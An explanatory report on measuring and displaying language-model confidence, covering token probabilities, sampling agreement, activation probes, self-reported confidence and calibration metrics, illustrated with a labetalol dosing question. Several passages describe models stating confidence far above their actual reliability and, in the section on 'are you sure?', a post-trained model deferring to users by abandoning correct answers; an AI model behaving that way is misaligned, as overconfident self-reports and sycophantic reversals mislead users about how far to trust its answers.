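# Showing users how confident a language model is, and what transparency about AI reasoning would require

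## What a language model's confidence is, and what users see of it today

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and use them to build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as search tools and office software. The models make factual errors, which read as fluently as their correct answers. The probabilities of the words a model chooses, and how often its answers agree when it repeats a task, give some evidence of whether an answer is reliable. Researchers describe these as measures of confidence or uncertainty.

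Whether the people who read the answers should see such traces is a question about transparency, a term with no agreed definition. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) focuses on the informational side of transparency, meaning what a company should disclose about a model or system so that people can understand it well enough for their purposes. Those purposes differ from person to person. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds a service on it, and the end user reads the answer and acts on it. One company is often both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Other deployers reach the model only through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and they see only as much of the model's workings as the developer makes available.

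### A question about a drug

Suppose someone newly prescribed labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, asks a chatbot for the usual starting dose. The chatbot replies that adults usually start on 100 mg twice a day, taken with food, and that a doctor may raise the dose later. This is right for most adults. Britain's NHS gives the same figure in *How and when to take labetalol*, and so does the US prescribing text in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Labetalol Hydrochloride*, which adds that dosage must be individualized.

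If the reply had been 200 mg twice a day, the sentence would have looked just as good. Even an informed reader would not find the figure odd, because 200 mg twice daily controls the blood pressure of many patients, according to emc's *Trandate 100 mg film-coated tablets*, the UK product text for a brand of labetalol. It is an ordinary dose for someone who has been on the drug for a while, but the wrong starting dose for most people. Labetalol lowers blood pressure more when a person is standing than when they are lying down. According to the label text that the US FDA holds for a generic version, about 2% of patients have symptoms from this, in rare cases fainting, most often two to four hours after a dose and especially after a large first dose. The same text describes the problem as uncommon when patients keep closely to the recommended starting dose.

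The person with the prescription has no sign on the screen by which to tell one reply from the other. Longer replies make this harder, since a single wrong figure can sit among nine correct statements. "If it's 90% right, what do you do?" asks Marjorie Freedman, who leads a project on testing medical chatbots, in USC Information Sciences Institute's *AI Gives Medical Advice Every Day. Who's Checking Whether It's Safe?*

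### How the model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the words "The usual starting dose of labetalol is", it might give 0.80 to "100", 0.12 to "200" and 0.04 to "50" (invented figures), and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. This step of picking a token, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. If the software draws tokens in proportion to the probabilities above, about one user in eight will read "200".

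A token probability applies to wording, so this does not mean that one user in eight is misinformed. "200 mg a day, in two doses" is the same advice as "100 mg twice a day", so part of the probability on "200" may belong to a correct answer. Measuring the model's confidence in the advice itself requires comparing whole answers by their meaning. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer in substance.

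A language model turns the incoming text into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, long lists of numbers called internal activations, may contain information about an answer that doesn't appear in the answer's text, and researchers have tried to estimate reliability directly from them.

A model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers adjust it using worked examples and human ratings of its answers, a stage called post-training. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points to growing evidence that models' probabilities match their actual rate of correct answers well before post-training, and that post-training degrades this match and makes the models more overconfident. Many models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that works towards the answer before giving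 it. Every token depends on all the text before it, so a chain of thought that has already settled on 100 mg will make "100" nearly certain in the final answer, however much the model went back and forth earlier. A reader who saw only the probabilities of the final words would miss that indecision.

### Three things called confidence

People who call a model confident may mean a probability inside its computation. Yona and her co-authors call one version of this intrinsic uncertainty, which is high when the model is likely to give conflicting answers to the same question and low when it would answer the same way again. Anyone could measure confidence in this sense by asking the model the same question enough times, whether or not the model ever states it in its answers.

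They may also mean the degree of belief the model states. A user can ask the chatbot how sure it is and get back a number or a phrase, which researchers call self-reported confidence. The model generates the number in the same way as any other text, although it looks like a measurement. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), after the model had answered, researchers sent it a separate request for a whole number from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". The instructions described 0 as almost no chance, 70 as being "moderately confident" and 100 as total certainty. "Moderately confident" is a loose description of 70, which read literally means a seven in ten chance of being correct. The study concludes, as its title says, that the reported number follows the model's commitment to its answer more closely than it follows the answer's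 correctness.

The last sense of confidence is tone of voice. "Adults start on 100 mg twice a day" sounds certain without stating any degree of belief, and most of the confidence users see is in the tone. In a study reported by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, chatbots answered health questions with steady confidence despite frequent errors, and refused only 2 of 250 prompts. They did best on vaccines and cancer, but the researchers still rated 22% of the vaccine responses and 26% of the cancer responses problematic.

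The three can differ for a single answer. Suppose the model gives 100 mg twice a day in 70 out of 100 attempts and some other dose in the rest. Its original sentence contains no hedge, and when asked for its confidence as a number, it writes 95. A user who reads the sentence, a user who asks for the number and an engineer who counts the attempts would each form a different impression of how confident the model is. Actual models show similar gaps. Yona and colleagues report from earlier work that models typically express high confidence even where their repeated answers would conflict. Bentegeac and colleagues (2025) found the certainty that chatbots report about their answers to medical questions so poor a guide that they advised clinicians and patients not to rely on it. They recommended token probabilities as a promising alternative.

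None of these kinds of confidence is the probability that the answer is right. A model that had learned the wrong dose could answer "200 mg twice a day" every time and report a confidence of 95 when asked. Researchers have to measure how closely each kind of confidence tracks correctness.

Users also have their own ideas of what confidence means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of reliability indicators in chatbots, participants explained it in diverse and sometimes contradictory ways. According to the study, someone who takes "85% confident" to mean that the answer has already been checked will probably check it less than someone who takes it to mean an 85% chance of being correct.

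### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the question

A low figure can also have different causes. The model may lack knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), in which case more training data or a web search would help. Or the question may leave something open that no amount of medical knowledge can settle, which Yona and her co-authors class as aleatoric uncertainty.

The labetalol question has both. For an older patient, emc recommends an initial dose of 50 mg twice daily, half the usual dose. A history of asthma rules the tablets out. For a hospital patient moving from the injection to tablets, the US text in Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* recommends 200 mg at first and a further 200 or 400 mg after 6 to 12 hours, while the UK text starts patients who have had the injection on 100 mg twice daily. If the model's answers split between 100 mg and 200 mg, it may be unsure of a fact, or it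 may be answering for two different patients or two different countries. A display that showed "70%" in either case would hide the difference. The user should look the dose up if the model lacks the knowledge, but if the question was incomplete, they should supply their age, their medical history and the reason for the prescription.

Users often ask such incomplete questions in practice. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested four models on 81 scenarios in which an adult asks whether it is safe to take more acetaminophen (paracetamol) or ibuprofen. The right answer depends on what the person has taken over the past 24 hours, and sometimes that history is incomplete. Across 1,620 responses, the models often had trouble with the rolling 24-hour window. Better models may overcome this reasoning error, but the person will still have to supply any missing medication history.

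A question can also stay open because people disagree about values. The UK text for labetalol allows its use in the first trimester of pregnancy only if the potential benefit outweighs the potential risk. Data can narrow the estimate of each, but the patient and her doctor have to judge how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Yona and her co-authors list a related source of doubt, uncertainty about how the model itself should behave, which they call normative. They argue that a single number is not enough to communicate these different sources of doubt, and that the wording should match the source, with "It depends on what you meant by X" in one case and "I do not recall X" in another.

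### What chatbots show their users

Products in late 2026 help users judge reliability in several ways, though little of this help concerns the model's own confidence. The simplest kind is a general warning. In November 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reported that Google was testing a larger notice beneath the generated summaries in its search results, with the words "Double-check important information", to replace a small line from that April. Such a warning is a system-level disclosure because it describes the system as a whole, so it would appear whether the labetalol dose in the answer was right or wrong.

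Links to sources are more specific to the individual answer. Gemini has a Sources button, although Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says that some responses have no links. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has highlighted people, places, products and ideas in its answers. Tapping one opens a side panel with key facts and sources, according to SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026*. These features let users check the dose if they already suspect a reason to.

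Google came closest to a visible mark of confidence with a feature that compared Gemini's statements with search results. In its help text of May 2024, Google explained that green meant the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange meant it had found content likely to differ. The colours show agreement with the web, although Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, presents them as a visual expression of uncertainty. Google also noted that the linked page was not necessarily what Gemini had used to write its answer. The feature may be gone. Google's help page was titled *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* in October 2024, but by May 2026 its title no longer mentioned double-checking.

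OpenAI's products contain a confidence judgement that users do not see. A release note of April 2026, reprinted in Devicebase's *Fast answers in ChatGPT* (2026), announces that ChatGPT will respond faster to common factual questions when it "has a high-confidence answer ready". The note does not explain what counts as high confidence or mention any mark that would let users recognise such an answer. ChatGPT does sometimes tell users that it does not know something, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don't know'* welcomed as a new humility. This is an answer-level disclosure, meaning information about one reply, but users get it only when the model happens to write it.

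### What developers give programmers

Deployers who wanted to build a better display would need raw signals such as token probabilities, which have become less available. Programmers call these logprobs because the interfaces report the logarithm of each probability. Google added them to its cloud service in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". By April 2026, programmers in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting that requests that had worked the day before now failed. The user J_Kvt later asked, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply said, without giving a reason, that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

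OpenAI's API reference still lists logprobs as an optional output, but the newest models restrict them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the request for logprobs unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which switches off the chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the company's most capable model and its near equal, don't have the "none" setting, so they give out no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but a deployer must turn off reasoning to get the probabilities. Earlier models supported logprobs inconsistently. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one programmer found that GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the chosen token, but that requesting two or more of the leading alternatives caused a server error.

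Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers an interface for programs originally written for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's page on it, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists logprobs as "Ignored". The page covers only this interface, not Anthropic's own. The compatibility interface also limits each request to one answer, so a deployer who wants to know how often Claude's answers agree has to send the question repeatedly and pay for each attempt. Deployers can use this method with any model that answers questions, because it requires nothing from the developer except more answers.

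Programmers, too, receive chains of thought in reduced form. Anthropic provides summaries of Claude's chains of thought through its own interface, but nothing of them through its OpenAI-compatible one. OpenAI's reference lists an encrypted version of the reasoning tokens as an optional output. A program can pass it back to the model in a later request but cannot read it.

### What a proposal to show confidence has to settle

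"Show users how confident the model is" could mean many different policies, so a proposal has to specify the signal, the audience, the range of answers covered and who decides. Token probabilities, sampling agreement, a reading of the internal activations and the model's own statement could each give the labetalol answer a different score. A pharmacist checking a prescription, a patient at home and a deployer deciding which answers to hold back have different uses for the same score. A confidence mark that makes sense beside a drug dose may mean nothing beside a poem or a view on a disputed moral question. The company could decide, or the user through a setting, or the law.

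## Four signals that could be displayed

To show its confidence in the labetalol dose, a chatbot needs a procedure that produces a score. The model computes token probabilities as it writes the answer. Sampling agreement comes from asking the question again and comparing the answers. A probe reads the model's internal activations, and self-reported confidence is generated text, like the answer itself. A deployer who receives only text from the model can use only sampling agreement and self-reports.

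### Token probability

To score a whole answer, the software multiplies together the probabilities of its tokens. If the question is $x$ and the answer $s$ consists of $N$ tokens, the probability of the sequence is

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. The result is the chance that the model would write exactly this string of words.

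Long answers score badly simply because they are long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, and twenty such tokens to about 0.12. The usual remedy is a length-normalised score, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Both answers now score about −0.105, which converts back to a probability of 0.9 per token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but conceded that it has some empirical success and little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the dose has 0.5, the average converts to about 0.96 per token.

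A deployer can avoid this by scoring only the tokens in the final answer. For a model that reasons first, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives a formula that multiplies the probabilities of the answer tokens alone, each conditioned on the preceding reasoning. This isolates "100 mg" but hides any uncertainty earlier in the chain of thought. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that reasoning systematically changes how reliable token-level signals are. Some researchers therefore score the reasoning too. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes methods that track how widely the model spread its probability at each token in the chain of thought.

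Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The developer always has access to them, and so does anyone who runs a model with public weights (the numbers it learned in training). Other deployers can get them only if the model's interface returns them, and the interfaces for GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.X models do not.

The signal misleads most easily when there are many ways to say the same thing. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* by adding a synonym of one option to a multiple-choice test. A sensible model would split its probability between the two synonyms, so each would look less likely than the original option did, even though the model's knowledge had not changed. The same problem arises in free text, where almost every answer has synonyms.

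### Sampling agreement

Suppose the model could reply to the labetalol question in three ways, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability of the wording | Starting dose it gives | Probability of that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100 mg twice a day" | 0.45 | 100 mg, twice daily | 0.75 |
| "200 mg a day, in two doses" | 0.30 | 100 mg, twice daily | 0.75 |
| "200 mg twice a day" | 0.25 | 200 mg, twice daily | 0.25 |

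A display built on the likeliest wording would show 45%. The claim that matters to the patient, 100 mg twice daily, has 75%.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, built a measure on this distinction and called it semantic entropy. Entropy describes how widely probability is spread. It is zero when one option has all of it and highest when every option has an equal share. Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of all wordings $s$ that share a meaning $c$, and then computes the entropy over meanings:

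$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

The entropy over the three wordings is −(0.45 ln 0.45 + 0.30 ln 0.30 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or about 1.07 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The entropy over the two doses is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or about 0.56 nats, so nearly half of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

Without the grouping, entropy can be the same whether a model's probability is spread over different answers or over different wordings of the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues use the example of a question about the capital of France. In one case, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In the other, it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 in both cases, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33 in the second.

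Nobody can list every possible wording, so in practice the software samples:

1. It sends the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer implies the other and the reverse, and two answers share a group only if both hold.
3. It adds up the probabilities in each group or, where the interface hides them, counts the answers. If seven answers in ten say 100 mg twice daily, that dose gets 0.7.

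Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well as using the probabilities.

The share and the entropy suit different purposes. Entropy is a single figure for the whole question, so a user who received "100 mg twice a day" would see the same figure as one who received "200 mg twice a day". The share is specific to each answer, so the first user would see 75% and the second 25%. Entropy is more useful to a deployer deciding whether the chatbot should answer at all.

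Most of the computation goes into generating the extra answers. Comparing ten answers takes at most 45 pairings, and Kuhn and colleagues used a small model to do it. Reasoning models need more computation because every attempt has its own chain of thought. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens per attempt. The method works only if the sampling is random. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model set to always pick the most likely token will give the same answer every time, regardless of its confidence.

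Errors in the grouping also distort the result. Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The grouping treated the year and the full date as different meanings, so the method flagged a probable error even though the answers did not conflict.

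### What a stable answer shows

When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong claims that are arbitrary because they change with the random numbers used in sampling. Resampling can expose confabulations, but not a misconception absorbed from the training data, because the model will repeat it in every attempt. Sebastian Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

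When a question has one right answer, agreement therefore limits how often the model can be right, but its accuracy could still be as low as zero. If the most common dose appears in 60% of attempts, the model can be right at most 60% of the time. If the same dose appears in every attempt, the model is either always right or always wrong.

Long reasoning seems to make agreement between attempts less informative. Del and colleagues compared short and extended reasoning in the open model gpt-oss-20b, using the same total number of tokens for each, and found that agreement was a markedly weaker guide with extended reasoning. This may be because the model considers and discards alternatives within a single chain of thought, so less of its uncertainty shows up as differences between attempts.

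Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing, which repeating the same question can't show. A model might give the same answer ten times to "What is the usual starting dose?" and a different one when the user asks what dose people begin on. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods, describes estimators that vary the input through paraphrases, meaningless extra tokens or altered prompts. The paraphrases need checking for changes in meaning, since dropping "starting" from the labetalol question would make 200 mg twice daily a reasonable reply. Changes that leave the content alone can also affect a model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that confidence depended on the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, and found the dependence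 half as strong with one of the paper's training methods.

The challenge "are you sure?" is harder to interpret. It contains no evidence about labetalol, but it becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next reply. If the model switches from 100 mg to 200 mg, its first answer may have had weak support, or post-training may have made the model too ready to defer to users. If it repeats the answer, it may be repeating a learned error. A display that treated every changed answer as a sign of uncertainty would assign low confidence to correct answers that a deferential model abandoned when challenged. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that rephrased questions and counterfactual scenarios could be used to cross-examine a model, but their experiments, like those of Del and colleagues, used resampling. High agreement in those experiments is not evidence that the model would give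 the same answer if the question were rephrased or the answer challenged.

### Internal-state probes

A probe learns from graded examples. Xi and colleagues built theirs for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B:

1. They had each model answer 10,000 trivia questions, and another language model marked the answers right or wrong. The researchers checked 700 of the marks by hand.
2. For each answer they recorded the activations at one layer of the model, at the last token before the final answer, when the chain of thought was complete.
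3. They fitted a simple statistical model, logistic regression, that predicts from those activations whether the answer is right.

On a new question, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights the probe learned, one per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The probe worked best on layers roughly 60–65% of the way through the models.

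Unlike a token probability, the probe's output directly estimates correctness, because the probe is trained on right and wrong answers. It mainly separates questions that the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. When a model had answered the same question both rightly and wrongly, the probe was much weaker at telling the right answer from the wrong one, and did no better than counting how often each answer occurred. Two users whose answers gave different labetalol doses might therefore see similar scores.

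Most of the work is in collecting graded answers and fitting the probe, which happens before anyone asks a question. Scoring an answer then takes very little computation. But a probe may work poorly on questions unlike those it was trained on. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that probes on an unchanged model usually generalised badly. They got better results by also adjusting the model, and a thousand graded examples were enough to do this. The probes of Xi and colleagues generalised better from trivia to other factual questions. On mathematics problems, they still ranked answers usefully, but their scores could no longer be read as probabilities.

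Only the developer, or someone running an open model, can read the activations. Xi and colleagues tried to get around this by teaching the model to state the probe's score. They had the model write sample answers, replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and trained a model from the same family on the edited texts. Users can then get a version of the probe's estimate by asking the trained model.

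One of their examples shows a probe going wrong. Qwen3-14B answered York when asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990, and put its confidence at 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score of 0.665 was lower than the model's own figure, but it still gave the wrong answer roughly two-to-one odds of being correct.

Probes may still help detect repeated errors that resampling misses. Liang and colleagues describe a very small model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, while its activations resembled those associated with uncertainty. In their tests on three older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations added only a little to the information from twenty sampled answers. On open-ended questions, activations helped most with errors the models had made confidently.

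### Self-reported confidence

The simplest procedure is to ask the model how confident it is. Del and colleagues had models rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100, without reworking the solution. The software divides the rating by 100. If there are several attempts at a question, it averages the ratings from the attempts that gave the most common answer.

Other versions combine the question with token probabilities. In a method called P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True" as the score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9:

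$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Each digit stands for the middle of a range, so 9 means 0.95. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9 and 0.4 to the digit 7, the score is 0.87. A user who saw only the most likely digit wouldn't know that the model also gave 7 a probability of 0.4.

A model can also express confidence in words such as "probably", without adding a separate number to its reply. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate model-written hedges from 0 to 100, then trained a small program to convert such phrases into scores.

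A model's self-reported confidence tends to track how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In the York example, the model's stated reason for its 85 was that it had "heard this before", but wrong answers can be familiar too.

Any user can get a self-report by asking the model how confident it is, which adds only a few tokens. However, *Probability is Not Enough* cites earlier work in which the wording of a confidence request could alter the chain of thought, leading to lower accuracy or overconfidence in mathematics. Asking after the model has answered at least leaves the original answer unchanged.

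### Comparisons on recent models

Early studies favoured sampling. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors in models such as Llama 2 better than token-based scores and P(True) did, and Kapoor and colleagues found that simply asking models of that period for their confidence gave poor estimates. Rankings from studies of newer models are less consistent.

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. On average, a single self-report of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than checking whether two attempts agreed. Agreement improved with more attempts, but with eight it still did worse than the average of the eight self-reports. Averaging agreement and self-report worked best, and with two attempts this combination outperformed either signal alone with eight. In law, however,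 agreement did better than self-reports, which were little better than chance.

Tao and colleagues compared four signals on the open model gpt-oss-120b: self-reports, P(True), disagreement in meaning, and perplexity (a length-normalised token score). Disagreement in meaning was the best guide to errors on one set of factual questions. Perplexity was best on the other two, though only narrowly on one of them. P(True) was close to chance on two of the three sets. The ranking also changed across question sets with GPT-5 mini, for which they did not use token probabilities.

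Xi and colleagues found that their probe outperformed self-reports in every comparison across two models and four question sets. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that token probabilities also outperformed self-reports when models had to flag unsafe or unsupported text with very few false alarms. That task has fixed labels, so it avoids the problem of synonyms.

None of these studies compares all four signals on one model, and none tests the GPT-6 models. Based on their results, a deployer who receives only text could still reasonably start by asking the model each question twice, requesting a confidence figure each time, and combining the figures with how well the two answers agree. A developer, who can read the model's activations, has good reason to test a probe as well.

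### Scoring a long answer

A reply about labetalol may also cover food, side effects and missed doses. Suppose it makes ten claims, and the dose has a 0.40 chance of being right while the other nine claims each have a 0.99 chance. The average is a reassuring 0.93, even though the dose is probably wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is only about 0.37. That looks alarming, but the reader needs a score attached to the dose itself to know which claim to check.

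In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) prepared uncertainty scores at three levels for an experiment on how people react to them. In one of their examples, a model giving a medical answer is highly confident about general facts but unsure about a detail concerning listeria. They scored each word by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens, converting the average back to a probability and subtracting it from one, so a higher score meant more uncertainty. For reasoning steps, they had the model divide its response into a central claim and arguments for or against it, then rate its uncertainty about each. For the whole response, they asked the model for a single score.

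Word scores take little compute, but they also depend on phrasing, so a word may score low because the model could have used a synonym. Step scores are only as reliable as the self-reports they are based on.

Scoring each claim by sampling takes more work. Farquhar and colleagues did it for GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Their software split the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. Regenerating sentences and comparing them would have failed, because one attempt might describe the person's family and the next their profession. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The software computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the claim's questions. A ten-claim reply with two questions per claim would need sixty extra answers.

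Scores at different levels can also contradict one another. For example, a response can have low overall uncertainty even though all its steps have high uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues reviewed their materials by hand to avoid obvious conflicts like this. A chatbot that generated such scores live would need to handle these conflicts automatically, or users would see them.

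## Three standards for a displayed confidence

Three standards apply when a chatbot shows "75%" beside the labetalol dose. Calibration requires that about 75% of the answers marked 75% are right. Discrimination requires that right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. Faithful confidence requires that the figure matches the model's own uncertainty about the dose, whether or not the dose is right. A display can meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

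### Calibration

The strict definition comes from work on forecasting. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed in 1982 that, whatever chance of rain a forecaster gives, it should rain on about that fraction of the days with that forecast. For a model that states a confidence $c$ with each answer, the requirement is

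$$P(\text{right} \mid c = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, often a tenth wide, and compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of right answers there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

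Zero is perfect. A model that marks every answer 95% and gets 75% of them right has an ECE of 0.20.

The Brier score needs no bins. If $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The penalty is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower penalties are better, and squaring the gap rewards accurate confidence. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, stating 75% brings an average penalty of 0.1875, while stating 100% brings 0.25. If the penalty were the gap itself, stating 75% would bring an average of 0.375 and stating 100% only 0.25, so a model trained on that penalty would learn to claim certainty. Statisticians call a score proper when the true probability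 is the best one to state.

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. If $n_k$ answers carry the label $c_k$ and a share $a_k$ of them are right, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1 - a_k)$$

The first sum is zero when the labels are calibrated. The second shrinks as the labels get better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

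### Discrimination

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. If there are $P$ such pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence in $C$ of them, and the two tie in $T$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{P}$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the scores. If answers marked 95% are right 60% of the time, a deployer can fix the calibration by relabelling them 60%, but this won't change the AUROC if the order stays the same.

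### Faithful confidence

Yona and colleagues measure the model's own confidence in a claim $A$ by sampling agreement, here the share of $k$ further answers $A_i$ that do not contradict it:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A_i \text{ contradicts } A]$$

They set this against the claim's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, which is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of its wording alone. In practice another language model estimates it. For a reply with $n$ claims,

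$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

The model in the earlier example gives 100 mg twice a day in 70 of 100 attempts and reports a confidence of 95. If the reader takes that number literally, the reply scores 1 − |0.95 − 0.70| = 0.75. It would have scored 1 if the model had reported 70. Anyone can compute this score for a single reply without an answer key, whereas calibration and discrimination are defined only for a set of graded answers.

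A plain average of this score is misleadingly high for a model that nearly always gives the same answer when asked again and always sounds sure. Yona and colleagues therefore prefer a version called cMFG, which gives equal weight to each level of the model's own confidence. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5, and leading models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7.

### One set of answers, four displays

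Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. Suppose too that it would repeat every one of these answers if asked again, so its own confidence is 100% throughout. Here are four ways to label the answers:

| Display | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on all 100 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90% on 50 (45 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
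| 99% on the first 50, 95% on the other 50 | 0.22 | 0.230 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 100% on all 100 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The constant 75% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a reader decide which answers to look up. Labels of 90% and 60% do better. The 75 right and 25 wrong answers form 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 45 × 20 = 900 of these pairs, the right answer is labeled 90% and the wrong one 60%. Another 825 pairs tie, 225 at 90% and 600 at 60%. Counting each tie as half gives 1,312.5 out of 1,875, or 0.70.

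Changing the labels to 99% and 95% keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a reader would now trust the weaker half far too much. The Brier score is worse than for the constant label, even though the constant label gives no information about any single answer. The last display is completely faithful, because the model would repeat every answer, but it has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four, and its AUROC is no better than chance.

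### The price of withholding doubtful answers

A deployer with a calibrated score could hide the answers that fall below some threshold. Yona and colleagues argue that this would hide too many correct answers, because discrimination is too weak. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The semantic entropy experiments of Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions in another study, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, though these models are now old.

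To show what such figures mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. Raising the confidence threshold until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5% also discarded 52% of the right answers.

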